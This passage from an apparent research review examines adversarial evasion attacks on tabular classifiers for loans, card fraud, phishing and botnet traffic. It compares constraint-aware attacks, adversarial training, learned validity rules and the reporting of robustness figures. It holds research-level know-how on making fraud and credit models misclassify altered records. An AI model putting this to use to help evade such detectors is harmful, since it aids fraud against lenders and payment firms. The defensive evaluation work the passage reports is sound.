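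Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) hardened two models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. These models classify new records using labelled rows supplied as context. A defender can therefore either adjust the model's weights, as in ordinary adversarial training, or leave the weights alone and replace context rows with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels.

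Both training attacks, CAPGD and CAA, enforced the rules. The $L_2$ budget was 0.3 in training and 0.5 in the final attack. The table gives accuracy under CAA, counting only records from the class an attacker wants to escape.

| Data | Model | No hardening | Weights, CAPGD | Weights, CAA | Context, CAPGD | Context, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
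| LCLD | TabICL | 10.2% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 25.2% | 31.8% | 31.2% | 25.9% | 69.4% |
| URL | TabICL | 20.2% | 16.8% | 22.6% | 31.0% | 75.6% |
| WIDS | TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 25.7% | 31.1% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| WIDS | TabICL | 30.5% | 14.8% | 32.2% | 50.3% | 54.7% |

Changing the context with CAA worked best throughout, while changing the weights did little and sometimes made things worse. TabPFNv2's precision on the phishing data fell only from 96.1% to 94.5%, so the gains don't seem to come from flagging everything.

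Hardening TabPFNv2's context with CAPGD, the weaker training attack, raised its accuracy on phishing addresses from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under CAA. A researcher who used the same gradient attack for training and testing would have concluded that the model was nearly safe. The botnet result is open to the same doubt, because PGD and FENCE are both gradient attacks.

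Djilani and colleagues also report how adversarial training affected specialised neural networks. On the loan data, it raised RLN's accuracy under CAA from zero to 63.0%, but TabNet stopped identifying any risky loans, even without an attack.

Adversarial training can also mean pretraining a foundation model on whole synthetic datasets that are difficult for it, as in *RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2026). This method improves accuracy on ordinary tables but is unrelated to evasion, and its training data contain no attacked records.

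*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* also used examples that ignore the rules to harden a neural network, which it trained on phishing and network-traffic data. A fifth of the training examples came from FGSM, an attack that takes a single full-size gradient step. Accuracy averaged over a range of attack budgets rose by 0.08 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy on unaltered records fell by 2–4%. The attacks used to test the network also ignored the rules, so it is unclear how much of the gain would hold against an attacker who has to obey them.

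## Does the fall in success reflect the model or the attack?

Researchers in this field disagree mainly about how to interpret a low success rate after filtering. In the earlier example, an unconstrained attack's success rate against a loan model fell from 60% to 3% once the researcher discarded the invalid records. Sheatsley and colleagues would attribute much of that fall to the rules, which leave an attacker few ways to fool the model, while Simonetto and colleagues would attribute it to the attack, which did not account for the rules.

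These views predict different results when the trained model, records and perturbation budget stay the same and only the attack's handling of the rules changes. If the success rate recovers once the attack enforces the rules during its search, the earlier fall was due to the attack. If it doesn't recover, the model is the more likely explanation, but this evidence is weaker because a failed attack doesn't prove that no valid adversarial examples exist.

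Few experiments isolate a single change this well. For example, CAPGD did far better than C-PGD on loans, but it also has adaptive steps, momentum and a second starting point, so the improvement can't all be attributed to its repair step.

### One network, four protocols

FraudBench (Zeng et al., 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test. It covers four financial datasets: LCLD, IEEE-CIS, Sparkov and CCFD. CCFD contains 284,807 card payments with anonymised columns. The LCLD version is larger than the one in earlier experiments, with 1,340,968 loans and 63 columns, which become 188 after one-hot encoding.

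For each dataset, the team drew a random tenth of the records, used 60% of those for training and kept 20% for testing. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers and attacked it with ten steps of CAPGD. The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.1 on standardised columns, so the attack could change a numeric value by up to a tenth of its column's standard deviation. They repeated everything with three random seeds, which is why the counts below are not whole numbers.

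CAPGD normally enforces the rules, but the baseline version in FraudBench does not. The team compared four protocols on the same trained network:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules.
- **Filtered:** the attack is the same, but the researcher discards invalid results afterwards.
- **Repair:** the attack repairs the record after every step.
- **Repair and mask:** the attack also leaves alone every column that a real attacker could not change.

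With both the repair and the mask, one step of the attack is

$$x^{(t+1)} = R\left(P_\epsilon\left(x^{(t)} + m \odot \Delta^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Delta^{(t)}$ is the change that the attack proposes. The mask $m$ has a 1 for each mutable column and a 0 for each immutable one, and $\odot$ multiplies the two column by column. $P_\epsilon$ brings the record back within the budget, and $R$ repairs it. (Because the repair comes last, a repaired value can end up slightly outside the budget.)

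On LCLD, the repair recalculates the instalment with the repayment formula, just as the standard CAPGD does.

On the two payment datasets, IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the repair rounds each one-hot block to a single category. With this experiment's budget of 0.1, that is always the original category. The repair therefore undoes any changes the attack made to the categories, and the attack has to succeed through the other columns.

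### The results

The table gives the number of valid flips, which are records that satisfy the rules and changed predicted class under attack. The PR-AUC in brackets measures how well the model ranks frauds or bad loans above other records. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of frauds in the data (0.035 for IEEE-CIS).

| Dataset | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtered | Repair | Repair and mask |
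|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | (0.308) | 3.7 (0.105) | 3.7 (0.306) | 2,071.0 (0.105) | 2,832.3 (0.105) |
| IEEE-CIS | (0.433) | 0 (0.075) | 0 (0.433) | 93.7 (0.079) | 4.3 (0.412) |
| Sparkov | (0.626) | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.626) | 17.0 (0.440) | 13.0 (0.501) |
| CCFD | (0.683) | 0 (0.598) | 0 (0.598) | not run | not run |

The filtered PR-AUC figures are easy to misread because the code must have put the original record back wherever the altered one was invalid. Zeng and colleagues say that they calculated the figures on the valid altered records alone, but the attack on IEEE-CIS produced no valid records, and the filtered score there equals the score without an attack. Because of this substitution, the filtered scores on the first three datasets are close to the scores without an attack.

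### Loans

On LCLD, filtering left 3.7 valid flips, about one in a thousand of the predictions the attack had changed. Repairing the instalment at every step raised the count to 2,071.0, and adding the mask raised it to 2,832.3. The network and budget were the same throughout, so filtering alone would have missed more than 99.8% of the valid flips this attack could find.

The attack found more valid flips when the mask left it fewer columns to change. Every valid flip that the masked attack found was also available to the unmasked one, so the mask can't help a perfect attacker, and the unmasked attack must have missed at least 760 valid flips. The attack produced about 2,830 flips, valid or not, with or without the mask, but only 73% were valid without it.

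The likely reason is that the repair covered the instalment but not rules such as that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. An attack that can change both numbers will sometimes break that rule. The mask freezes columns from the credit bureau, so the attack can no longer break rules that involve only those columns.

FraudBench counts any changed prediction as a flip, however, so the 2,832 flips are not all wrongly approved loans. Many are probably good loans that the model now flags as bad, which no borrower would want. When a fifth of loans go bad, a PR-AUC of 0.105 is about the lowest possible, and it means the model ranked almost every bad loan as safer than almost every good one. The attack could hardly have produced this ranking without changing the scores of both groups.

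The network was also weak before the attack. It reached 0.308, when a random ranking would have reached about 0.2. A model that weak may give different inputs similar scores, which would make it easier for small changes to reorder them.

The 2024 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues support the same conclusion on loans, with five other network designs. LowProFool, a gradient attack that does not enforce relations between columns, left the accuracy of all five almost unchanged, at between 66.4% and 69.2%. CAPGD reduced it to between 0.2% and 55.5%. Across their four datasets, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records on which both LowProFool and C-PGD failed, while LowProFool succeeded on three.

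An attack that ignores relations between columns does not always have a success rate near zero, though. BF\*, the graph search in the same study, handles column types but not relations. With invalid outputs counted as correctly classified, it still cut RLN's accuracy on loans from 68.3% to 38.9%. On botnet traffic, it cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 13.0%, where CAPGD had no success. BF\* can change only a few columns, so it probably avoids breaking many of the rules even though it doesn't take them into account. PGD's zero success rates after filtering are therefore due in large part to its changing every column at once.

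### Real card payments and the effect of the mask

On IEEE-CIS, the repair raised the number of valid flips from zero to 93.7, out of about 198. PR-AUC was 0.075 without the repair and 0.079 with it, so the attack lost very little when it had to leave each card with a single brand.

The figure of 93.7 is probably too low. The rules for this dataset also ban negative amounts and counts, which the repair did not fix. If a count is already zero, any decrease makes the record invalid. Setting negative values back to zero would be easy and might have made many of the other 104 flips valid.

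The IEEE-CIS results resemble those for the loan data until the mask is applied. The mask cut the valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3 and raised PR-AUC to 0.412, close to the network's 0.433 without an attack.

A mask helps an imperfect attack by removing columns whose changes would break rules, but hurts it by removing columns that the model relies on. On the loan data, borrowers can influence columns that matter to the model, such as loan amount and stated income, so the attack lost no flips and more of its outputs were valid. On IEEE-CIS, much of the predictive information seems to lie in columns that a fraudster does not control, so the attack lost nearly all its flips.

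The card model therefore seems to be safe mainly because of limits on the attacker, and much less because of the rules about which records can exist. That safety depends on the mask being right, and outsiders have to guess which of the anonymised columns a fraudster could influence. Zeng and colleagues call their mask conservative. If fraudsters can affect more columns than it allows, the figure of 4.3 is too low.

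### Simulated card payments

Of the results in FraudBench, those on Sparkov best support the view that unconstrained attacks exaggerate the danger. The unconstrained attack reduced PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, about what a random ranking would score. With the repair, PR-AUC fell only to 0.440, and the attack produced 17.0 flips, all valid. The mask reduced the number of flips to 13.0.

The categorical columns explain most of the difference. Sparkov has 11 columns, but three of them (state, merchant category and gender) become 67 of the network's 75 inputs after one-hot encoding. Without the repair, the attack could change each of these 67 inputs by up to 0.1, so a payment could be partly in several states. The repair left the attack only the eight numeric columns to change.

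Even so, 17 flips are not negligible. The test set contains only about 150 frauds, so if every flip were a missed fraud, the attack would have hidden at least a ninth of them. The low count also doesn't show that the model would withstand a fraudster who simply buys from a different kind of merchant. That switch changes two one-hot entries by 1 each, ten times the budget's limit, and none of the four protocols allows it.

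The unconstrained result thus largely holds on LCLD but mostly does not on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the other two datasets with rules. On IEEE-CIS it holds after the repair but not with the mask, while on Sparkov the repair alone removes most of the attack's effect.

### The control and its limits

CCFD serves as a control. Its columns are mathematical mixtures of the original ones, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them. Every altered record therefore counts as valid, and filtering changed nothing, as expected.

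CCFD is a weak control. It shows that the filtering code does not distort results when there is nothing to filter, but it can't show whether data without rules are easier to attack. The attack flipped no predictions on CCFD, so filtering had no successes to remove. The test set also has only about ten frauds, and the PR-AUC of 0.598 under attack has a standard deviation of 0.262 across the three seeds, about three times the drop from 0.683.

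The difference between 3.7 and 2,832.3 valid flips on LCLD is too large to be chance, but the difference between 17.0 and 13.0 on Sparkov could easily be chance with only three seeds. FraudBench also doesn't report the number of records attacked, so its counts can't be converted into valid success rates.

Ten gradient steps is a short search, and the team did not run MoEvA2 or CAA. This matters more for the low counts than for the high ones. A better attack could only add to the 2,832 valid flips already found on loans. But the counts of 4.3 and 13.0 on the payment datasets might rise a great deal, as they did on botnet traffic, where a longer search by MoEvA2 broke networks that had seemed safe.

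FraudBench also doesn't answer the question for the tree models that many lenders and payment companies use. CAPGD needs gradients, so FraudBench attacked those models with other methods, and only under the unconstrained and filtered protocols.

One of these methods was Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. On the loan network, 38.9% of its altered records were valid, compared with 0.1% for unconstrained CAPGD. However, the filtered PR-AUC was 0.305, almost the same as the 0.308 without an attack, so most of the valid records must have been harmless, perhaps because the attack had barely changed them. A high share of valid records is therefore evidence of a strong attack only if the same records also fool the model.

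### Opposite conclusions from the same phishing data

Published results conflict most directly on the Phishing dataset, which Sheatsley and colleagues used to argue that rules protect a model. *CaFA* repeated the test on the same ten columns of that dataset, with rules learned by the same Valiant algorithm. Its attack reached a valid success rate of 87.6%, while it reports at most 60% for the earlier attacks. It disputes the conclusion that such rules seriously hinder an attacker.

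The new attack, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tables. It scales each step to the range of the column, rounds columns that hold whole numbers, and switches a category when the gradients from several steps point to another one. It stops as soon as the model makes a mistake. An extension called CWL0 runs TabPGD repeatedly, each time freezing the column that contributed least, so that the final record differs from the original in only a few columns. A solver then corrects any rule violations, changing as few columns as it can.

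*CaFA* also tested a stricter set of learned rules, called denial constraints. Each constraint lists comparisons between two records that cannot all be true at once. The table shows valid success rates on the same phishing network under both sets of rules. The figures before repair come from attacks that did not use the learned rules, although TabPGD always respects column types.

| Attack | Valiant rules, before repair | Valiant rules, after repair | Denial constraints, before repair | Denial constraints, after repair |
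|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheatsley's PGD, re-implemented | 2.8% | 32.4% | not run | not run |
| PGD, tuned | 3.3% | 67.1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| TabPGD | 54.7% | 82.5% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 77.7% | 87.6% | 47.4% | 58.5% |

The table is better evidence than the comparison with the published 60%, because the two studies differ in several ways. Every row of the table uses the same network, and the Valiant rules are the same for all four attacks. Under those rules, the valid success rate after repair ranges from 32.4% to 87.6% depending only on the attack. Someone who ran only the first attack would have thought the model much safer than it was.

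### What differed between the two studies

Some of the differences made the task easier for *CaFA*. Its solver could change up to half of the ten columns, while the repair by Sheatsley and colleagues could change only a fifth. The earlier study also kept each altered page within the range of values seen in its own class, so that a phishing page would still behave like one, but *CaFA* describes no such limit.

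*CaFA*'s way of counting may also add a few points to its success rate. The paper divides successes by all the test records, including the 5.3% that its network misclassified without any attack. Those records could count as successes even if the attack contributed nothing.

The networks also differed in size. Sheatsley and colleagues used one hidden layer of 20 neurons for this dataset, and *CaFA* used five layers of 128. Both networks were about 94–95% accurate on ordinary pages, but one may still have been easier to fool than the other.

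If these differences had made the new test much easier overall, the old attack should have done better on it. Instead, its re-implementation scored 32.4%. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from the attack, unless the re-implementation was faulty. That is possible, since the original code was not public and the people who rebuilt the attack were presenting a rival to it.

The size of the changes probably matters as much as the search method. The Valiant rules divide each continuous column into a few ranges (six in *CaFA*) and can't detect a change that stays within one of them. TabPGD can move a numeric column by at most a thirtieth of its full scale, so most of its changes would go undetected. The PGD attack in the earlier study moved such columns by 0.01 per step and could have crossed a third of the scale after 35 steps.

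The 87.6% is therefore good evidence that these particular rules gave the model little protection. It is weaker evidence about real phishing pages, because some records that passed may break real rules that the coarse ranges don't cover.

The denial constraints made the task harder for every attack that *CaFA* tested under both sets of rules. Tuned PGD made the network misclassify every page, but only 0.3% of its records were both valid and misclassified, and repairing them afterwards raised this to 2.3%. TabPGD reached 67.0% on the same network. Besides handling the rules differently, PGD had a much looser limit on the size of its changes, which may have moved its records further from any valid one. Still, at least two thirds of the pages had a valid adversarial example, and PGD found one for very few of them. Whether the remaining third had one is unknown.

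CWL0 helped under the Valiant rules, but under the denial constraints it lowered the valid success rate after repair from 67.0% to 58.5%. A record with as few changes as possible probably crosses the decision boundary by only a small margin, so even a modest repair can move it back.

On a bank marketing dataset, the choice of rules made an even larger difference. TabPGD had a valid success rate of 88.5% under the Valiant rules and 28.4% under the denial constraints. The attack and the network were the same, so the 60-point difference comes from the rules and from how well the solver could satisfy them without undoing the attack.

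## Are the enforced rules the right ones?

Every valid success rate depends on the list of rules that decides what counts as valid, and one way the list can be wrong is by missing a rule. Suppose a researcher leaves out the rule that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. An attack on 1,000 loans then finds 400 misclassified records that satisfy the list, but 150 of them break the missing rule. The researcher reports a valid success rate of 40%, when the correct rate is 25%.

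A list of rules can also be too strict. The range limits for LCLD are the smallest and largest values in the training data. If the smallest loan in that data were 1,000, an application for 950 would break a rule, although the lender might well grant it. An attack that got this application approved would count as a failure, so the valid success rate would be too low.

Let $G$ be the set of all records that could really occur, and $V_\Omega$ the set of records that satisfy a list of rules $\Omega$. Write $C^*_G$ and $C^*_\Omega$ for the success rates of a perfect attacker who has to stay within each set. Then

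$$G \subseteq V_\Omega \;\Rightarrow\; C^*_G \le C^*_\Omega, \qquad V_\Omega \subseteq G \;\Rightarrow\; C^*_\Omega \le C^*_G$$

A list of rules that errs only by accepting impossible records can overstate the vulnerability but not understate it, and the reverse is true of a list that errs only by rejecting possible records. Most real lists make both errors, so the result can be too high or too low. A real attack also misses some valid examples, which lowers the estimate.

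### Written rules and learned rules

Most researchers write the rules by hand. They did so in 14 of the studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and extracted the rules from data in five. An expert can state an exact relation, such as the repayment formula, more cleanly than it could be extracted from any amount of data. But experts can forget rules, and outsiders can't always check their work. For example, the rules for the Luxembourg bank's overdraft model are confidential, so Ghamizi and colleagues could only publish made-up rules of similar complexity.

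*Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), a doctoral thesis written with the same bank, distinguishes two kinds of rules. Some describe the world, such as the rule that a payment must have a positive amount. Others follow from how the columns are computed, such as the rule that the average payment over the last ten days cannot exceed the largest payment in that period. Anyone who has the code that computes the columns can work out the second kind, and these rules are never too strict.

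Even these rules can fail on real data. On a phishing dataset, the share of links that are empty and the share that lead to other sites should add up to at most 1. *CaFA* found that this holds for 99.9% of the 10,000 pages, so about ten break it. Either someone measured those pages wrongly or the columns don't mean quite what their names suggest.

Learning the rules from data requires no expert, but the data only cover what has happened so far. Sheatsley and colleagues compared some of their learned network rules with what engineers know. One rule correctly stated that a packet with identical source and destination addresses and ports never gets a reply. Another stated that connections with certain errors in their opening exchange were spread across many destination machines. That pattern came almost entirely from past probe attacks, in which an intruder scans a network for available services,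 and nothing obvious prevents future intruders from behaving differently.

Learning the rules is also practical only for tables with few columns. The running time of the method Sheatsley and colleagues used grows exponentially with the number of columns. The three datasets in *CaFA* have 10, 11 and 13 columns, while the loan data have 47 and the botnet data 756. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* takes its cross-column rules from *CaFA*'s learning method, because such rules are hard to specify by hand.

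### How the two learning methods differ

Both studies use a version of Valiant's algorithm in which each rule has one value for every column. A record satisfies the rule if it has the rule's value in at least one column. With three columns, a rule might be "the client is a student, or is married, or is aged 36 to 50".

Rules like this are very lenient, because a record breaks one only if it differs from the rule in every column. An attack that changes a single value in an ordinary record therefore breaks a rule only if that column was the only one satisfying it. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that the strictest version would accept only the training records.

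Denial constraints compare one record with another. For example, a constraint might forbid a loan from having a lower instalment than another loan if its amount and rate are at least as high and its term is no longer. To check an altered loan, the method compares it with a real one from the training data. If the real one is the genuine loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, with an instalment of 332.14, the impossible loan with the same amount, rate and term but an instalment of 300 fails the check. A loan of 9,900 at the same rate and term with an instalment of 300 is also impossible, since the correct instalment is 328.82, but it passes because its amount is smaller than 10,000.

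Comparing the altered loan with more real loans would catch that case too. But pairing every constraint with every training record produces far too many checks, so *CaFA* pairs each constraint with only one record in its main experiments. Its constraints can therefore only approximate the repayment formula. As a possible defence, *CaFA* suggests adding columns computed by arithmetic too complicated for denial constraints to represent.

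The two methods also treat exceptions differently. Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule as soon as one record breaks it, so a single typing error in the data can remove a correct rule. FastADC, the program that *CaFA* uses to find denial constraints, keeps a constraint as long as violations stay below 1%. This protects correct rules from typing errors, but it also treats accurate records of unusual people as errors when they break a constraint.

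FastADC finds more constraints than the attack can use. *CaFA* takes 10,000 of the most concise ones and ranks them by a weighted score that includes how much of the data supports each constraint and how often records break it. The researchers set the weights by trying different values and inspecting the rankings, so this automated selection still depends on human judgement.

### Testing the rules on bank clients

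*CaFA* measures the quality of a list by its completeness and soundness. A list is complete if every possible record satisfies it ($G \subseteq V_\Omega$), and sound if every record that satisfies it is possible ($V_\Omega \subseteq G$). Nobody can write down every possible record, so *CaFA* estimates both. It estimates completeness as the share of genuine test records that satisfy the list.

Estimating soundness requires records that could not occur in reality. *CaFA* makes them by taking a genuine record that satisfies the list and randomly changing a value so that the record breaks a rule known to hold, which it calls a "golden" rule. The estimated soundness is the share of these altered records that the list rejects.

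The main test used 1,500 clients from a bank-marketing dataset, in which a model predicts who will buy a service. The four golden rules came from earlier work by Deutch and Frost. Two link the number of earlier contacts to the outcome of the previous campaign, which should be "unknown" for a client with no earlier contacts. The other two say that students are single and at most 35 years old, and that administrative staff have a secondary education.

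| Learned rules | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted (completeness) | Planted violations caught (soundness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small list | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, main list | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest list | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's 51,000 rules miss more than nine in ten of the planted violations, and 100 denial constraints do about as well. If Valiant's rules miss as many violations on phishing pages, the 87.6% valid success rate that *CaFA* reached there under those rules is less reliable. The 2021 study by Sheatsley and colleagues used learned rules of the same type. Those rules probably accepted many impossible records, so real rules could protect a model more than the study suggested.

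The main list of denial constraints catches ten times as many violations, but it rejects 11.7% of genuine clients. On the other two datasets, the corresponding lists reject 4.6% of genuine web pages and 15.3% of the people in Adult, a dataset for predicting income. Each constraint may reject very few clients, but a client who breaks any one of the 5,000 is invalid.

This undermines an assumption behind constraint-aware attacks, that the search starts from a valid record. For about one bank client in nine, the original record already breaks the listed rules. The attack then has to alter a real client's data to fit the rules before it can succeed, and if it can't, the classifier looks robust.

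*CaFA* chose the list of 5,000 because it had the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of completeness and soundness:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.883 \times 0.751}{0.883 + 0.751} \approx 0.81$$

F1 treats accepting an impossible record and rejecting a possible one as equally bad, which is convenient but hard to justify for a security test. A defender who fears missing an attack would rather accept some impossible records, as Sheatsley and colleagues did, while someone who wants proof that a weakness is real would rather reject some possible ones.

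### How golden are the golden rules?

The soundness figures are reliable only if the four golden rules are true, and at least one of them is false. *CaFA* reports that 99.8% of clients satisfy the rule that students are single and no older than 35. The other 0.2% of the 45,000 clients is roughly 90 students who break it. Such students are unusual but obviously possible, yet a list that rejects a married student of 40 is still credited with catching a violation.

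The rule about administrative staff is also more a pattern than a requirement, since a graduate can take an office job. Half of the golden rules therefore test whether a list captures what is typical of the bank's clients, and only the two about earlier contacts test whether a record makes sense.

The planted violations may also be easier to catch than an attacker's. *CaFA* draws each replacement value at random from the values that break the golden rule, so a student's new age could just as well be 80 as 36. Attacks make small changes where they can, so a list that catches 75.1% of random violations may catch a smaller share of an attack's violations.

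### Attacks with and without the learned rules

*CaFA* then compared its own attacks with older ones under the main lists of denial constraints. The table gives each attack's valid success rate against a neural network on each dataset, averaged over three runs of 1,000 records. "Without" means that the attack could not use the learned rules, although TabPGD and MoEvA2 still respected column types. "With" means that a solver repaired the results of PGD and TabPGD, while C-PGD and MoEvA2 used the rules as penalties during the search.

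| Attack | Phishing, without | Phishing, with | Bank, without | Bank, with | Adult, without | Adult, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 14.1% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| C-PGD | not run | 3.4% | not run | 10.9% | not run | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 38.7% | 43.5% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| TabPGD | 19.3% | 67.0% | 9.9% | 28.4% | 16.3% | 32.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 47.4% | 58.5% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 20.4% | 32.4% |

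Access to the rules raised the valid success rate in every comparison, and TabPGD gained the most. This supports the view that filtering understates what an attacker can do. On the bank data, TabPGD's valid success rate is 9.9% when its output is filtered, about a third of its rate with a repair.

Changing fewer columns partly made up for not knowing the rules. On phishing pages, without the repair, TabPGD's successful records differed from the originals in 5.5 columns on average. CWL0's differed in about 2, and its valid success rate was more than twice as high.

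MoEvA2 did much worse here than in the experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, where it succeeded on almost every loan and botnet record against a neural network. On the bank data, giving it the rules lowered the share of its records that satisfied them from 66.4% to 47.5%. The search is therefore not handling the 5,000 penalties well, and its low success rate is weak evidence of how many valid examples exist. The researchers who ran it were also presenting a competing attack, though they used the official code.

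Some of the low rates may include no successful attacks. *CaFA*'s rates can count records that the network misclassified before any attack, which make up 11% of the bank test data. If these records satisfied the rules as often as the others, an attack that changed nothing would score about 9.7%. MoEvA2's 8.8% is below that, and C-PGD's 10.9% is barely above it. The same calculation for Adult gives about 11.8%, so its rates of 20% to 32% are better evidence of successful attacks.

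The ranking of the attacks depended somewhat on the model. Against TabNet, MoEvA2 beat TabPGD with CWL0 on two of the three datasets when neither attack could use the rules. When both could, TabPGD with CWL0 won on all three datasets, for example by 43.7% to 30.7% on Adult.

*CaFA* also varied the number of denial constraints on the bank data while keeping the attack and the network the same. The valid success rate fell from around 78% under a list with an F1 score of 13%, about that of the list of 100, to around 30% under a list with an F1 score of 80%. *CaFA* interprets the drop as a sign that high-quality rules make attacks harder.

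That is only part of the explanation. The longer list excludes many impossible records, which makes the lower figure more accurate, but it also excludes real clients who are unusual. The experiment can't show how much of the 48-point drop comes from each effect. The 78% rate is probably too high because the short list stops so few violations, but the 30% rate could be too high or too low. Better rules might give a rate closer to 50% than to 30%.

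### Do deployed systems check the rules?

Invalid records are harmless only if something stops them before they do damage. Sheatsley et al. and Zeng et al. both assume this happens, but neither study documents a bank, payment company or network operator that rejects invalid records, and there is little published evidence on whether such organizations do.

Ghamizi and colleagues give the most detailed account of a working system. When a payment would overdraw an account, the Luxembourg bank's payment software requests approval from the scoring system, which builds the record from a dozen sources. The bank always rejects amounts above a fixed maximum, which is a rule on a single column. A human expert reviews the model's rejections and may overrule them.

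Neither safeguard tests whether the columns are consistent with each other. An attacker also wants the model to approve a request, and approved requests skip human review. The bank later checks whether the customer repaid, but by then the money is gone. Simonetto describes a similar system at the same bank, in which a model also decides what a person inspects, by quarantining suspicious transactions.

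Some impossible combinations still can't arise, because the bank, like a phishing detector, assembles the columns itself. A form with a fixed list of options is also unlikely to produce fractional categories. For rules like these, the claim that invalid records are harmless is convincing even without a filter.

The case for discarding inconsistent records is much less convincing for columns that the applicant fills in. Someone who lies on a loan application can state a monthly income of 5,000 and an annual income of 30,000, even though no honest applicant's record would contain both. Unless the lender compares the two figures, the model will score the record, and an attack that filtering had discarded as invalid would work.

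Learned rules are the least likely to protect a deployed system. Sheatsley and colleagues have only proposed that network operators could use theirs to pick out traffic that deserves attention. A bank would have trouble using *CaFA*'s main list in this way. The Luxembourg bank handled about 440 overdraft requests a day, so a filter that rejected 11.7% of genuine requests would wrongly stop about 50 customers a day. If no system enforces such a list, a record that breaks it still reaches the model, and may well describe a real person.

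The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues comes closest to testing input checks. It includes a defence that pulls any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before the model scores the record. Against the attack with both repair and mask, this defence left PR-AUC on loans at 0.105. It made the model do worse on IEEE-CIS, where PR-AUC fell from 0.412 to 0.367, and on Sparkov, where it fell from 0.501 to 0.326.

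The check had little chance of working, because the attack moved each value by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. The check also looked at one column at a time, and the records it was run on already satisfied the stated rules. A test would settle the matter if it sent records with inconsistent columns to a complete system and counted how many reached the model. *CaFA* leaves testing complex deployed systems, in which models work alongside expert-written rules, to future research.

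## How published robustness numbers should be read

Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 records that a model had classified correctly, and the model misclassifies 900 of the altered records. Only 10 of the altered records satisfy the rules, and the model misclassifies 5 of those 10. The researcher can truthfully report this run in at least four ways.

| Reported figure | Calculation | How invalid records count |
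|---|---|---|
| 90% success | 900 / 1,000 | like any other record |
| 0.5% success | 5 / 1,000 | as failed attacks |
| 99.5% robust accuracy | 995 / 1,000 | as correctly classified |
| 50% accuracy on valid records | 5 / 10 | not at all |

The 0.5% vulnerability and the 99.5% robust accuracy express the same result. A better attack might find more valid examples, so the model's vulnerability is at least 0.5% and its robust accuracy is at most 99.5%.

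The 50% accuracy on valid records is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It rests on 10 records, so even for this one attack the underlying rate could be from about 19% to 81%. It can also be higher for an attack that succeeds more often. Suppose a second attack finds a valid, misclassified record for 400 of the 1,000 originals and barely changes the other 600, which stay valid and correctly classified. Accuracy on valid records would then be 60%, so the model would look safer even though the second attack succeeded 80 times as often as the first.

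### Invalid records counted as correct

In their paper on CAA, the attack that combines gradients with an evolutionary search, Simonetto and colleagues count every invalid output as correctly classified. They attack only records from the class an attacker wants to escape and skip any record the model already misclassifies.

Robust accuracy under this convention starts from the model's ordinary accuracy, not from 100%. If the 1,000 records in the example were the correctly classified part of a set of 1,250, the model's accuracy would be 80% without an attack and 79.6% with it. The attack would have lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and the rest of the gap from 100% would be the model's ordinary errors.

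When a model's robust accuracy exactly equals its ordinary accuracy, the attack may have produced no valid records that could count against the model. In the comparison of three gradient attacks on five botnet detectors, all 15 robust accuracies equal the detectors' ordinary accuracies to the last printed digit. A detector that resisted every valid attack would give the same figures, so readers can't use them to distinguish a safe model from a failed attack. A longer evolutionary search later reduced the robust accuracy of three of the five detectors to almost zero.

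### Accuracy on valid records only

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, from November 2026, uses the fourth convention. A kernel machine classifies a record by its similarity to the training records. The study compares a neural network with kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine, two kernel machines, the second of which also learns which columns should matter for similarity. It attacks all three with the method from *CaFA*, which alters a record and then uses a solver to repair it. The table shows results for the bank marketing data at three perturbation budgets. The accuracies under attack cover only the records that satisfy the learned rules at that stage.

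| Model | No attack | Budget | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 87.8% | 0.01 | 90.3% | 84.3% |
| | | 0.03 | 89.5% | 80.8% |
| | | 0.075 | 78.5% | 64.6% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 89.7% | 0.01 | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| | | 0.03 | 90.5% | 85.6% |
| | | 0.075 | 91.9% | 85.9% |
| Recursive feature machine | 89.7% | 0.01 | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| | | 0.03 | 79.9% | 66.2% |
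| | | 0.075 | 76.4% | 70.8% |

An attack meant to cause errors should not raise the neural network's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.3%, and a larger budget should not make the recursive feature machine safer, as it appears to between 0.03 and 0.075. The likely explanation is that the percentages describe different clients. Each attack leaves a different set of compliant records, and those records may be easier to classify. Some clients may have been excluded before the attack changed anything, since *CaFA*'s main list of rules rejects more than a tenth of genuine bank clients.

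The same problem affects comparisons between models, because each model's score may rest on different clients and on a different number of them. If a share $v$ of the altered records complies and the model's accuracy on them is $a$, then the share of all records that end up both valid and misclassified is

$$v(1-a)$$

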